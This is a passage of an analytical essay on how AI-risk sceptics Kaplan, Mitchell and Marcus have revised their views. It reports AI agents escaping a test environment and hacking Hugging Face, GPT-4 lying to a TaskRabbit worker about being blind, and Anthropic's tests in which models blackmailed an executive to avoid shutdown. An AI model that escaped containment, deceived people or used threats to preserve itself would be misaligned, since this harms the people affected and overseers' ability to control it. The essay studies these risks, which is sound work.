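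This explains how Kaplan could raise his estimate of what AI can do so much without raising his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If a takeover requires desires, and programs have none, then making a program far more capable makes it a far better tool without making a revolt more likely. In 2016 he had two reasons for calm, one about AI's capability and one about its lack of desires. ChatGPT invalidated the first, so his case now depends entirely on the second.

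In the interview published on 8 October 2026, Kaplan told Lehmann it was "complete and absolute nonsense" that a machine would wake up, realise that people are exploiting it and decide to wipe them out. He was less categorical when Mounk asked him in September about extinction in general, saying he couldn't rule it out but ranking it with aliens landing tomorrow. His certainty applies only to that film plot, and not to cases like Bostrom's paperclip machine, which never wakes up and resents nobody. As Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, people who fear AI have long argued that it could kill everyone without malice.

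Kaplan has some support here. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They dismiss the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants things affects what it will do, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious.

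But Stockfish will defend its king against moves its programmers never saw, and a player can predict its moves well by assuming that it wants to win. It's uncertain whether programs will pursue goals this persistently outside chess, and their lack of an inner life doesn't settle the question. Kaplan himself made a similar point about ethics in 2016, when he said that machines don't have to *be* ethical as long as they behave ethically. By the same standard, a machine that behaved as if it wanted power would be dangerous even if it didn't want it.

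It would also need some power to start with, and Kaplan himself expects AI to have some. He told Huawei that AI systems "will be managing our institutions and our organizations".

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026, well after the second guide, was the first serious test of Kaplan's argument. He told Mounk that the public had the story wrong. By his account, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety controls to see what they could do, which he thought reasonable. It then started one program, which launched about a thousand agents in parallel, each with its own problem to solve. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate or get out, but the test environment was so badly designed that they could. Kaplan called this incompetence and negligence, and accused those responsible of diverting attention from it with talk of machines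 that "broke out".

Singal describes the same events more darkly. In his account, agents that should have been isolated found ways to communicate and coordinate that OpenAI had never anticipated, and they hacked both OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

The two accounts are compatible. Kaplan is mostly explaining who was to blame, and he may well be right about that, while Singal is describing what the software did once the barriers failed. Kaplan compares the incident to a toy whose makers didn't foresee that a child might choke on it, and to a car that crashes because testers have cut the brake line. But unlike a toy or a car, the agents were pursuing a goal. They were trying to do well on a test, and they entered another company's computers to do it. Negligence by the makers doesn't rule out misalignment, and is one of its likeliest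 causes.

Kaplan usefully corrects the more sensational headlines by pointing out that there was one program, not a horde of conspirators, but this isn't very reassuring. Copies of one program are likely to share its faults, whereas a thousand people would have different scruples, and some might have refused to join in or raised the alarm.

### Does AI's help outweigh its danger?

Kaplan also argues that AI's benefits are too great to hold it back. He made this case most clearly in 2016, when he said that self-driving cars would kill some people but far fewer than human drivers do, so there was an ethical obligation to get them on the road as quickly as possible. He expects generative AI to discover drugs and help with climate change. By this reasoning, if AI prevents enough other disasters, the world may be safer with it even if AI itself is somewhat dangerous.

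If AI's benefits and risks come as a package, anyone deciding whether to accept it has to weigh them together, and the answer depends on the size of the risk. The usual reply, that a benefit in one area doesn't cancel a risk in another, is therefore too strong if taken literally. Suppose that disasters unrelated to AI have a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity by 2100, and that AI would halve it, saving one percentage point. Humanity comes out ahead if AI's own extinction risk is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' figure from the 2022 tournament, but would be safer without AI if the risk is 3 per cent, the experts' figure. So Kaplan's argument works only if he starts with a low estimate of AI's danger, and it can't support that estimate.

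The reply is stronger when the benefits can be separated from the risks. Self-driving cars prevent some deaths and cause others on the same journeys, but a program that helps chemists find drugs doesn't require anyone to run a thousand hacking agents in a poorly secured test environment. If developers can find cures without creating that danger, the cures don't justify it. Cars and the internet also give people a chance to correct their mistakes.

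### The risks he does take seriously

Kaplan worries about many kinds of misuse. He told Publishers Weekly that authoritarian governments could use generative AI to spread disinformation and suppress dissent, that "frightening new weapons" would change war, and that criminals could swindle people on an unimaginable scale. He and his wife have agreed on a safe word in case someone clones one of their voices to ask for a banking PIN. He also fears that lonely people will turn to endlessly patient machines for the comfort they should get from each other.

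Kaplan told Mounk that biological warfare and possibly nuclear war are real existential risks, unlike AI, which he called a made-up one. But if AI made biological weapons easier to build, it would increase a risk he already accepts, even if it had no desires of its own.

Kaplan looks to earlier technologies for remedies. Cars once shared the streets with horses and pedestrians, and cities responded with lane markings, traffic lights and stop signs. In 2016 he thought robots might need something like professional licences, which they could lose for misconduct, and he used the law on dangerous dogs as a guide to when owners should be held responsible for what their machines do. He now talks about testing, reasonable controls and product liability. Liability could not compensate for an accident that killed everyone, but it would give companies a good reason to build better test environments,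 which should make accidents of every size less likely.

Kaplan told Huawei that a pause in AI development would be "a big mistake" and was impossible, because new technology spreads at its own pace. He said the people calling for one were worried that AI would come alive and take over. This is unfair to the March 2023 letter, which raised other concerns too. Developers also have more control over the pace than he allows. In the week Singal was writing, OpenAI announced that it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns, though this was far less than the industry-wide halt the letter proposed.

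### Kaplan on the five points

Kaplan's view has changed most on timing. He once likened AGI to alchemy and now thinks it may already be here. His view of extinction has hardly changed since 2016. He can't rule it out but doesn't think it is worth worrying about. He has never put a number on its likelihood, but he compared it with an alien landing both in 2016 and more recently. In 2016 he based that comparison on his belief that nobody was on the path to superintelligence, and he hasn't given an equally good reason for it since. He still sees misuse and careless engineering as the ways AI could cause harm, but he now takes them more seriously, especially with agents. He told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, unlike agents. He still thinks we should keep building AI and treat it as a powerful product that needs good design and sensible rules.

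## Melanie Mitchell: a 2019 guide and the essays that followed

Melanie Mitchell agrees with Kaplan's surviving argument, that programs don't want anything, but she also has a theory of intelligence. She thinks understanding, common sense and values are inseparable, so a machine without them would be too clumsy to outwit humanity. Language models cast doubt on that theory because they can do so much without a body or a childhood.

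Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. She did her doctorate under Douglas Hofstadter, and her 2019 guide opens with his fears about AI, which she doesn't share.

### The verdict of 2019

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, Mitchell explains how AI systems work and how they fail. One of her students trained a neural network to pick out photographs that contained animals. It did well, but mostly by detecting blurred backgrounds, which are common when photographers focus on an animal, so it could score well without learning what an animal is.

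She thought this kind of failure would persist until machines had common sense, meaning the vast unspoken knowledge about objects and people that children pick up by living among them. She expected that to take a very long time. In her last chapter she put superintelligence far down the list of near-term worries and argued that the real problem was machines with too little intelligence. People would trust these brittle systems with decisions the systems didn't understand, and wouldn't see the mistakes coming.

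In October 2019, Mitchell argued against the idea of superintelligence in a New York Times essay about *Human Compatible*, a new book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. (She also argued against him on a podcast from Munk Debates, a Canadian debating series.) Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to return carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides that the best way is to get rid of people. Mitchell found this unconvincing because such a machine would have to understand humans well enough to defeat them all, yet fail to grasp that they wanted a better climate in order to live in it. She argued that general intelligence in people can't be separated from emotions, social life and a sense of what matters. If that is also true of machines, one intelligent enough to defeat humanity would not misunderstand its goal so badly.

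The evidence for this came entirely from humans and other animals, since no machine in 2019 was generally intelligent. It was a reasonable guess that the same holds for machines.

### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10 per cent chance of extinction?

In the spring of 2023, campaigners told audiences that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Mitchell checked the claim in a newsletter essay and was not convinced. Sundin recommended her essay to his readers in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and complained that Max Tegmark, Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari were repeating an untrue claim.

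The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The organisers wrote to 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, about 17 per cent. Only 162 of those answered the question behind the slogan, which asked, without setting a date, how likely humans were to lose control of advanced AI and so suffer extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, so "half of AI researchers" referred to about 81 people who had chosen to answer a survey on the subject.

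Some of these objections are stronger than others. The number 162 is small because the organisers gave different wordings to different people, which is a sensible way to test whether the wording matters. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the medians for two versions, 5 and 10 per cent, may differ only because different people answered them. The organisers add in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 95 per cent of those who started the 2023 edition finished it, so few people could have quit because they objected to the questions.

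But we can't learn from this about the people who never opened the email. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face. She ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers, and she suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard.

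Campaigners have since used a better-supported figure from the same survey. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a broader question, on which 48 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The complaint about 162 people doesn't apply to this figure, although the "e.g." allowed respondents to count disasters short of extinction.

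Mitchell was right that the survey was too weak to support the slogan. But its weakness isn't evidence that the danger is small, and she offered no estimate of her own.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in Toronto against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for it. The Hub (2023) published interviews recorded with all four before the debate, in which the two sides did little to address each other's arguments.

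Tegmark described three ways AI could end humanity. A misaligned system might destroy people as a by-product, much as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. A murderous person might get hold of an obedient superintelligence. Or people might gradually lose control through competition, as companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals beat those without them. Bengio used the reasoning behind the paperclip example, and added that a machine protecting itself might try to please or fool people as well as control them. He didn't know whether such machines were three years away or thirty, but thought people should start preparing for them now.

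LeCun replied that AI safety was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He said engineers would build machines that had no wish to dominate, and wouldn't build any they couldn't make safe.

Mitchell told The Hub that today's AI systems have no agency or desires. She expected AI to worsen disinformation and bias and perhaps to disrupt economies, but she didn't think any of that amounted to an existential threat. She thought such a threat could plausibly arise only if a malicious person used AI, but she doubted that AI would give that person any new power of destruction. She argued that complex societies are fragile in some ways but also resilient, because any attack has to get through layers of institutions and technology.

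This resilience argument works best against a sudden shock. It is weaker against Tegmark's third route, in which the institutions meant to protect people gradually hand their own decisions to machines. When the interviewer raised a similar scenario, Mitchell argued instead that AI wouldn't be capable or autonomous enough to replace people in the near future.

Much of her case therefore depended on timing, which the motion didn't mention. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, a writer on Bengio's side points out that if astronomers found a huge meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat. The writer agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end but disagrees that this justifies near-certainty about the next thirty years. Other researchers are already working on causal reasoning, built-in knowledge of physics and learning through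 a body. Thirty years earlier, the neural networks that now dominate the field were obscure.

Mitchell also told the audience that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. The same writer replied that by this logic climate change is a distraction from obesity. A commenter objected, reasonably, that public attention is limited and people have to decide where to direct it. But they can't decide that sensibly without some idea of how likely extinction is, so the distraction argument can't replace an argument about likelihood.

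Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarised each speaker's position while admitting that he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark. In his account, LeCun put the risk on a par with that of an asteroid strike, while Mitchell refused to give a number but clearly thought it was even lower. Von Wendt first listed 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

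Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported a result of 61 to 39, but the organisers' final count was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records this as a win for Mitchell and LeCun, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them.

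Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points is the net shift. The result would have been the same if 10 per cent had moved towards Mitchell and 7 per cent away from her. Von Wendt didn't know how many people had answered the email, so the swing may only reflect who replied.

### Can a chatbot lie without meaning to?

By the time of the debate, there were already reports of AI systems deceiving people, and Mitchell had a method for dealing with such reports. In a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she warned against "wishful mnemonics". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the 1976 passage in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase. McDermott wrote that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is assuming what he ought to prove, and should instead call it G0034 and see whether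 he can still convince anyone that it understands something. "Lie" and "blackmail" raise the same problem, because both words normally imply that somebody knows the truth and intends to mislead or threaten.

Her first test case involved GPT-4 and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The press reported that GPT-4 had hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve one, and had lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell looked into it and told The Hub that GPT-4 couldn't hire anybody or even reach the web. A human tester had typed everything in and suggested TaskRabbit.

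This largely refutes the claim that GPT-4 acted on its own initiative, but not the claim that it lied. According to OpenAI's report, the model itself came up with the excuse about its eyesight. When the testers prompted it to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

By July 2025, the examples had become more dramatic. That month, Mitchell used her newsletter, *AI*, to introduce her final column for the journal *Science*, on why chatbots lie, gaslight and blackmail. Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known blackmail tests. They gave a model control of a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Several companies' models threatened to expose him, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the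 shutdown.

Mitchell explains this sort of behaviour by how developers train the models. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, including stories about scheming machines, and becomes very good at playing whatever role its prompt suggests. Developers then train it further on human ratings, which can reward pleasing answers over true ones. A prompt that includes a machine facing shutdown, a guilty secret and a deadline strongly suggests a blackmail story. On this view, the model is continuing a familiar plot, and its behaviour can be explained without supposing that it fears being switched off.

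She used the same approach in "Magical Thinking on AI", a September 2025 reply to the columnist Thomas Friedman. Friedman wanted the United States and China to regulate AI together because he believed superintelligence was approaching, and he relied heavily on his friend Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she replied that others had already debunked his examples, such as a system "teaching itself" a language or a chatbot with a hidden agenda, and that training data could explain them.

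The role-playing account is plausible and testable. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent when it concluded that it was being tested. If the model were just acting out a story, we might expect more blackmail when it recognised the story as fiction. This evidence is only suggestive, since what a model writes about its beliefs may be unreliable or part of the act.

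Even if Mitchell is right about the cause, her explanation is not very reassuring. If the email account is real, the executive receives the threat whether or not the sender means it. Kaplan's argument had the same weakness, because harmful behaviour doesn't require human-like understanding. Von Wendt applies the point to larger dangers. He thinks that to become uncontrollable, an AI would need a model of the world that included itself as part of its plans, but nothing like human feelings or experience.

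*Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* replies to Mitchell's argument from common sense. Common sense includes both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and moral rules, such as that it's wrong to murder a friend for his belongings. An intelligent human sociopath knows both but acts only on the facts. The writer expects machines to be like this too, unless researchers find a way to prevent it. Russell's climate machine could then do harm without misunderstanding anyone.

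I don't think Mitchell has a good answer to this as a point about what is possible, but she has a better one about what is likely. As a commenter on von Wendt's post observed, even if a very intelligent machine *could* have almost any goal, we can infer little from that about which goals real machines will have. Today's chatbots usually work out what people mean from sloppy instructions, which is some evidence against the old picture of a machine that takes every order literally. In Nordell's June 2025 interview with her, *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*, Mitchell said this picture arose because AI researchers had equated intelligence with rational problem-solving for seventy years, and so imagined a monomaniacal superintelligence that would pursue its goal by any means.

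Her explanation of deceptive behaviour would also matter for prevention, so the dispute over whether to call the behaviour "blackmail" is partly about how to stop it. Behaviour that a model has picked up from stories should change when testers change the plot or developers change the training data, while a settled goal should survive such changes.

### What she conceded by 2026

In a July 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked Mitchell what had surprised her most. She said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get AI this far.

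Strogatz also reminded her of a conversation about five years earlier, when they had discussed a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to start again if somebody moved the paddle up a few pixels. She had said then that such machines couldn't transfer their brilliance to anything else. She now replied that the old program was specialised, and that she no longer knew how to talk about transfer when a model had been "trained on everything".

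Mitchell also softened her position on creativity. She had written in the guide that a creative system must be able to understand and judge its own work, and that no existing computer could. Strogatz described how an AI system had recently solved the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell said she considered this creative. She then compared it with a program from the 1970s that produced many mathematical ideas, most of them worthless, and needed a human to pick out the good ones. She wanted to know how the new system had recognised that it was on the right track. She still applied her old standard, but now treated whether machines met it as an open question.

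Her main essay of the year, The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, came out on 8 June. The author's note still names the 2019 guide and mentions no new edition. In the essay she lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing scientific problems among AI's achievements, and asks why the same systems sometimes fail at primary school problems. People in the field call this unevenness jagged intelligence. Researchers at Apple, for example, added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190 regardless of the fruit's size, yet every model they tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind.

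The experiments she describes date from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the systems of mid-2026. She also warns that a model may do well on a test because it saw the answers in training or found a shortcut, and this point has lasted better. She told Strogatz about a system that still answered questions about scientific diagrams after researchers took the diagrams away. She wants AI researchers to learn from psychologists, who have spent a century designing controlled experiments for subjects that can't explain themselves, such as babies and animals.

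But jaggedness also counts against Mitchell's 2019 argument that the parts of intelligence can't be separated, so a machine couldn't be both brilliant and obtuse. In 2026 she describes machines that win medals in mathematics but make mistakes when a problem mentions small kiwis. If a machine can have some abilities without others, it could also be skilled at hacking or persuasion without being concerned for the people affected. Mitchell could reply, perhaps rightly, that such a machine isn't generally intelligent, but it would still have those skills.

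Bad benchmarks are also a reason to distrust both boasts about superhuman AI and reassurance, because they can't show what a system can or can't do. Mitchell emphasises failed forecasts, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outdo radiologists within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. But her own surprise shows that sceptics can be wrong too.

On risk, the Yale essay mostly repeats what she had said before. A language model, she writes, has no body, no conception of itself and no "self-generated desires or motivations". She treats the rogue agent with a human-like hunger for power as a metaphor, which chatbots encourage by calling themselves "I", and notes that it leads people towards drastic regulation such as limits on computing power. She contrasts it with the view that AI is a cultural technology, closer to a library or a market than to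 a mind. That comparison doesn't fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later very well, because a library can't break into anything. Ignoring that difference will mislead regulators just as much as imagining that AI lusts for power.

### A changed view of machines and an old view of the danger

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Serious harm from brittle systems that people trust too much | Disinformation, bias and economic disruption, but nothing existential | Far-reaching social change, probably gradual |
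| Likelihood of an existential catastrophe | Too remote to rank among near-term worries | Lower than an asteroid strike, by von Wendt's reading | No figure |
| Timing of human-level AI | Very far off | Not in any near future | Unclear whether anyone can predict it |
| Route to harm | Misplaced trust and misuse | Misuse, as the only plausible route to a catastrophe | Misplaced trust, unpredictable failures and companies' incentives |
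| Remedy | Regulation, with biology and medicine as models | Regulation, with optimism about governments | Better experiments, tools for seeing inside models, and public decisions about AI's uses |

Mitchell has revised her view of what language models can do, refined her account of how they differ from people, and restated her verdict on risk. Her views have changed most on timing. In 2023 she said flatly that there wouldn't be a post-human world. In 2026 she told Strogatz about her son, who is doing a doctorate in machine learning and worries that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. Mitchell said she didn't know whether she would feel the same at his age.

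That uncertainty should also affect how likely she considers an existential threat. In 2023, one of her main reasons for dismissing it was that capable, autonomous machines were far off, and she is no longer so sure that they are. Her remaining argument, that the machines have no desires of their own, is no more of a guarantee than when Kaplan makes it.

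## Gary Marcus: from Rebooting AI to Taming Silicon Valley and after

Gary Marcus has a lower opinion of language models than Kaplan or Mitchell, and like them he doubts that machines will soon turn on people. He is much less reassured by this than they are, because he worries about disasters caused by careless people putting unreliable software in charge of something important. In July 2025 he announced that he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct, although his opinion of AI's abilities had not improved.

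Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He spent years studying child psychology and then founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He was an early critic of neural networks. Writing about Hinton's work in The New Yorker in 2012, he warned that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". Marcus still had the line in his slides for a talk in May 2023.

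### Rebooting AI

Marcus wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019) with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university. They argue that neural networks learn statistical patterns without understanding the world behind them, so the networks do well on familiar cases and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. They list nine risks of relying on such systems. One is that people who see a program do something clever assume it understands what it is doing and then trust it with more than it can handle.

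In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis treat a robot uprising as a joke, advising worried readers to shut the door because the robots of the time had great trouble with doorknobs. They worried more about unreliable systems than superintelligent ones, because a machine that can't open a door can still misread a scan or drive into a pedestrian.

Davis had answered Bostrom more seriously in a 2015 review of *Superintelligence*. He thought a machine clever enough to outwit humanity could learn human moral standards from everything people have written. He suggested that its makers could name some admirable people, all of them dead, and tell it never to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. This proposal has the same weakness as Mitchell's argument from common sense, because the machine could know what those people would have disapproved of and still not care.

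Marcus had once been less relaxed. In a 2013 essay for The New Yorker, *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that machines would probably outdo people at nearly everything before the end of the century. Once they could improve themselves, he wrote, the risk of their outwitting humans in battles for resources "cannot simply be dismissed". In the years before ChatGPT, though, he mostly told the public that superintelligence was far away. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports him saying at a seminar that machines were still a long way from diagnosing patients or helping around the house. The title of Behavioral Scientist's interview with him states his advice: *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, he wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as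 Imminent as You Might Think* that human-level AI was still "light-years away".

### Why mediocre AI can be dangerous

In late March 2023, Marcus surprised some of his colleagues by publicly backing Hinton's concerns about AI and signing the pause letter. People speculated on Twitter about whether he had changed his mind. Marcus answered in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs had "not in fact changed". He still thought, like LeCun, that language models would not lead to AGI, and he didn't see runaway self-improvement as an immediate possibility.

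More people were now using the models, and companies were connecting them to other software. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. Marcus called the danger "Mediocre AI", by which he meant unreliable but widely deployed systems. He argued that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. People of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history, he argued, and a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

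Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that language models would let criminals produce phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in much larger numbers, and that terrorists could use them to gather information. Marcus thought that terrorists with such tools, perhaps helped by mass-produced propaganda, could cause a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He had mentioned a 1 per cent risk on Twitter, but explained that this was only a thought experiment. He wrote that nobody had any idea of the real odds, except that they were not zero.

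Kaplan's and Mitchell's main objection doesn't apply to this argument, because the argument doesn't require a machine to want anything. It also explains how a sceptic about AI could consistently become more alarmed in 2023. If danger depends on both what a system can do and what people let it do, ChatGPT increased the danger because people let AI do more, even if, as Marcus believes, it hardly changed what AI could do.

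The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Mediocre tools help most where quantity matters. A criminal can send a million clumsy messages and needs only a few victims, but a tool that often makes mistakes is much less useful for making a pathogen, which requires getting a long series of difficult steps right. Marcus's low opinion of the technology therefore makes it harder for him to explain how it would lead to the worst outcomes on his list. He also took the CAPTCHA story as evidence that a language model could trick a person, but Mitchell found that a human tester had done most of the work.

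### "Overblown", with conditions

On 16 May 2023 Marcus testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman. He compared the new systems to "bulls in a china shop", powerful, reckless and difficult to control. He asked for a safety review before companies release a system widely, like the one American regulators require for new drugs. He also wanted a federal agency for AI and an international body to research AI safety. He pointed out that Altman had talked about jobs when asked about his worst fear. Altman then admitted that he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", a phrase Marcus used again two years later.

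Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after the hearing, but Marcus did not. He explained why in an interview in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He wasn't personally very concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was more worried that companies were building systems they couldn't control very well, which he thought posed many risks, though perhaps not literally existential ones. He also wondered why people who believed in an existential risk were still working on the technology.

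Marcus offered a more concrete scenario in which somebody uses AI to manipulate the stock market, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into a nuclear war. The AI doesn't need to be very intelligent, because people make the fatal mistakes. Asked to go further, he was less sure and said, "Extinction? I don't know."

Marcus's verdict was less firm than the headline word "overblown" suggests. He had said "for now", and his reason was that nobody had described a convincing way for everyone to die. If someone came up with a more convincing scenario, he would have to reconsider, even if AI had not improved.

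### Taming Silicon Valley

Marcus had other worries at the time. In an interview with Calcalist (2023), he expected patients to die after following false medical advice, and criminals to extort money from families with deepfakes of kidnapped relatives. He also thought programs that write code without understanding security would leave holes for hackers.

*Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) turns such worries into a list of twelve immediate threats from generative AI:

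- political disinformation, market manipulation, accidental misinformation and defamation;
- deepfakes made without consent, other crime, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons;
- bias, leaks of private data, and the use of creative work without permission;
- too much reliance on unreliable systems, and damage to the environment.

Extinction is not among the twelve immediate threats he lists, but its absence from a list of immediate threats is little evidence of what Marcus expected in the longer run. Most of the twelve follow naturally from *Rebooting AI*. A system that can't tell true from false will spread falsehoods by accident, and people who want to spread them deliberately can use it despite its errors.

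Marcus's remedies changed more. In 2019 he and Davis mostly wanted researchers to build better machines, with common sense and some grasp of cause and effect, so that people would have good reason to trust them. By 2024 Marcus thought better engineering was not enough, because the companies had too little reason to do it. One chapter of *Taming Silicon Valley* covers the "moral descent" of Silicon Valley, and others describe how technology companies manipulate public opinion and government policy. He wants the law to give people rights over their data and to make companies liable for the harm their products cause. He also wants companies to disclose what they trained their systems on, independent experts to check those systems, and a dedicated agency to keep the rules up to date. If governments won't act, he suggests the public boycott generative AI.

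These proposals suit a danger that depends on how much power and access AI systems are given. A law can stop companies from putting unreliable language models in charge of a hospital or a weapon, even though it can't make the models reliable. As in Kaplan's case, liability wouldn't help after the worst disaster because nobody would be left to sue, but a review before release doesn't have that limit.

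### July 2025: "maybe 3%"

In May 2025 Marcus debated Liron Shapira, a podcaster and volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI systems. The episode notes, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (Doom Debates, 2025), present the debate as a dispute over whether p(doom) is about 50 per cent or less than 1 per cent.

Two months later, Marcus recalled the debate in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. He had told Shapira that a catastrophe was likely but literal extinction was "vanishingly unlikely". He argued that people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread around the world, so AI might kill some of them, but hardly all. He thought AI was unlikely to become malicious any time soon, and had always found scenarios like Bostrom's paperclip machine contrived. His main fear was bad actors, and he thought people would eventually stop even someone who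 made biological weapons at home, though perhaps after a lot of damage.

Marcus now put the risk at "maybe 3%", which he called "much higher than a month ago". The nearest thing to an earlier figure is Shapira's "less than 1%", and by that measure the estimate would have at least tripled. Marcus attached no date to either figure.

The reason was Elon Musk and his AI company, xAI. On 8 July, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network. At the launch of Grok 4 the next day, Musk said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to a bad outcome, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and Marcus was terrified that he now seemed only mildly concerned.

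Several other things alarmed him that week. xAI attributed the Hitler posts to a few small changes, and Marcus inferred that the company mostly handled alignment by trial and error. Musk seemed to be planning to train the next model on material he approved of, and Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering, once on a question about pizza. An Anthropic employee, who declared his conflict of interest, accused xAI of ignoring safety practices that other developers followed. On the morning Marcus was writing, The Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

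Marcus listed eleven things someone might need "to really screw up the planet". Most describe the person, who has global reach, devoted followers, leverage over governments, a taste for risk and either malice or reckless indifference. Two describe the AI, which must be massively empowered, though "not necessarily very smart", and poorly controlled by its owner. He thought Musk fitted the description. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, and almost no regulation restrained him.

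To his credit, Marcus weakened nearly every part of the story himself:

| What the route needs | What he pointed to | What he said on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful and reckless owner | Musk's reach, followers and remarks at the launch | Musk was rapidly losing political influence and might return to his earlier caution |
| Poorly controlled AI | Grok's antisemitic and violent output | Grok was "a long way from AGI" and hardly able to plan world domination |
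| Robots | Musk's ambition to build tens of billions | The chance of even a billion this decade was near zero |
| Military systems | The Defense Department's use of Grok | Somebody might come to their senses and keep language models out |
| No regulation | Voluntary safety standards that xAI ignored | There was still time to prepare |

This route falls between misuse and misalignment. A billionaire gives a program too much power and too little supervision, but he doesn't mean to kill anyone, and the program may not be pursuing a goal of its own. The 2023 example of an idiot with the nuclear codes was similar, except that the idiot was a person.

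Marcus's opinion of the technology had not improved, and if anything, Grok confirmed it. He doubted that anyone could align a language model through its training data alone, because he thought such a model couldn't represent moral principles or reason about them. He blamed xAI in particular because other developers' models mostly didn't share Grok's habits.

### Can one bad week justify the change?

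Much of what worried Marcus was not new. Musk had owned a social network, a rocket company and a car company for years, and Marcus noted that Grok had already caused trouble in 2023. By Marcus's account, Musk had even had more political influence a few months earlier, when Marcus still thought extinction vanishingly unlikely.

The news from xAI also concerned only one developer, but for a disaster that one careless owner could cause, the least careful company is the right one to watch. If four companies test their models carefully and a fifth doesn't, the average may look good, but the public is still exposed to the fifth. Marcus seems to have learned a moderate amount about xAI that week. Musk's remarks showed how he thought about the worst case, and the Hitler posts showed that small changes could get past whatever checks xAI had.

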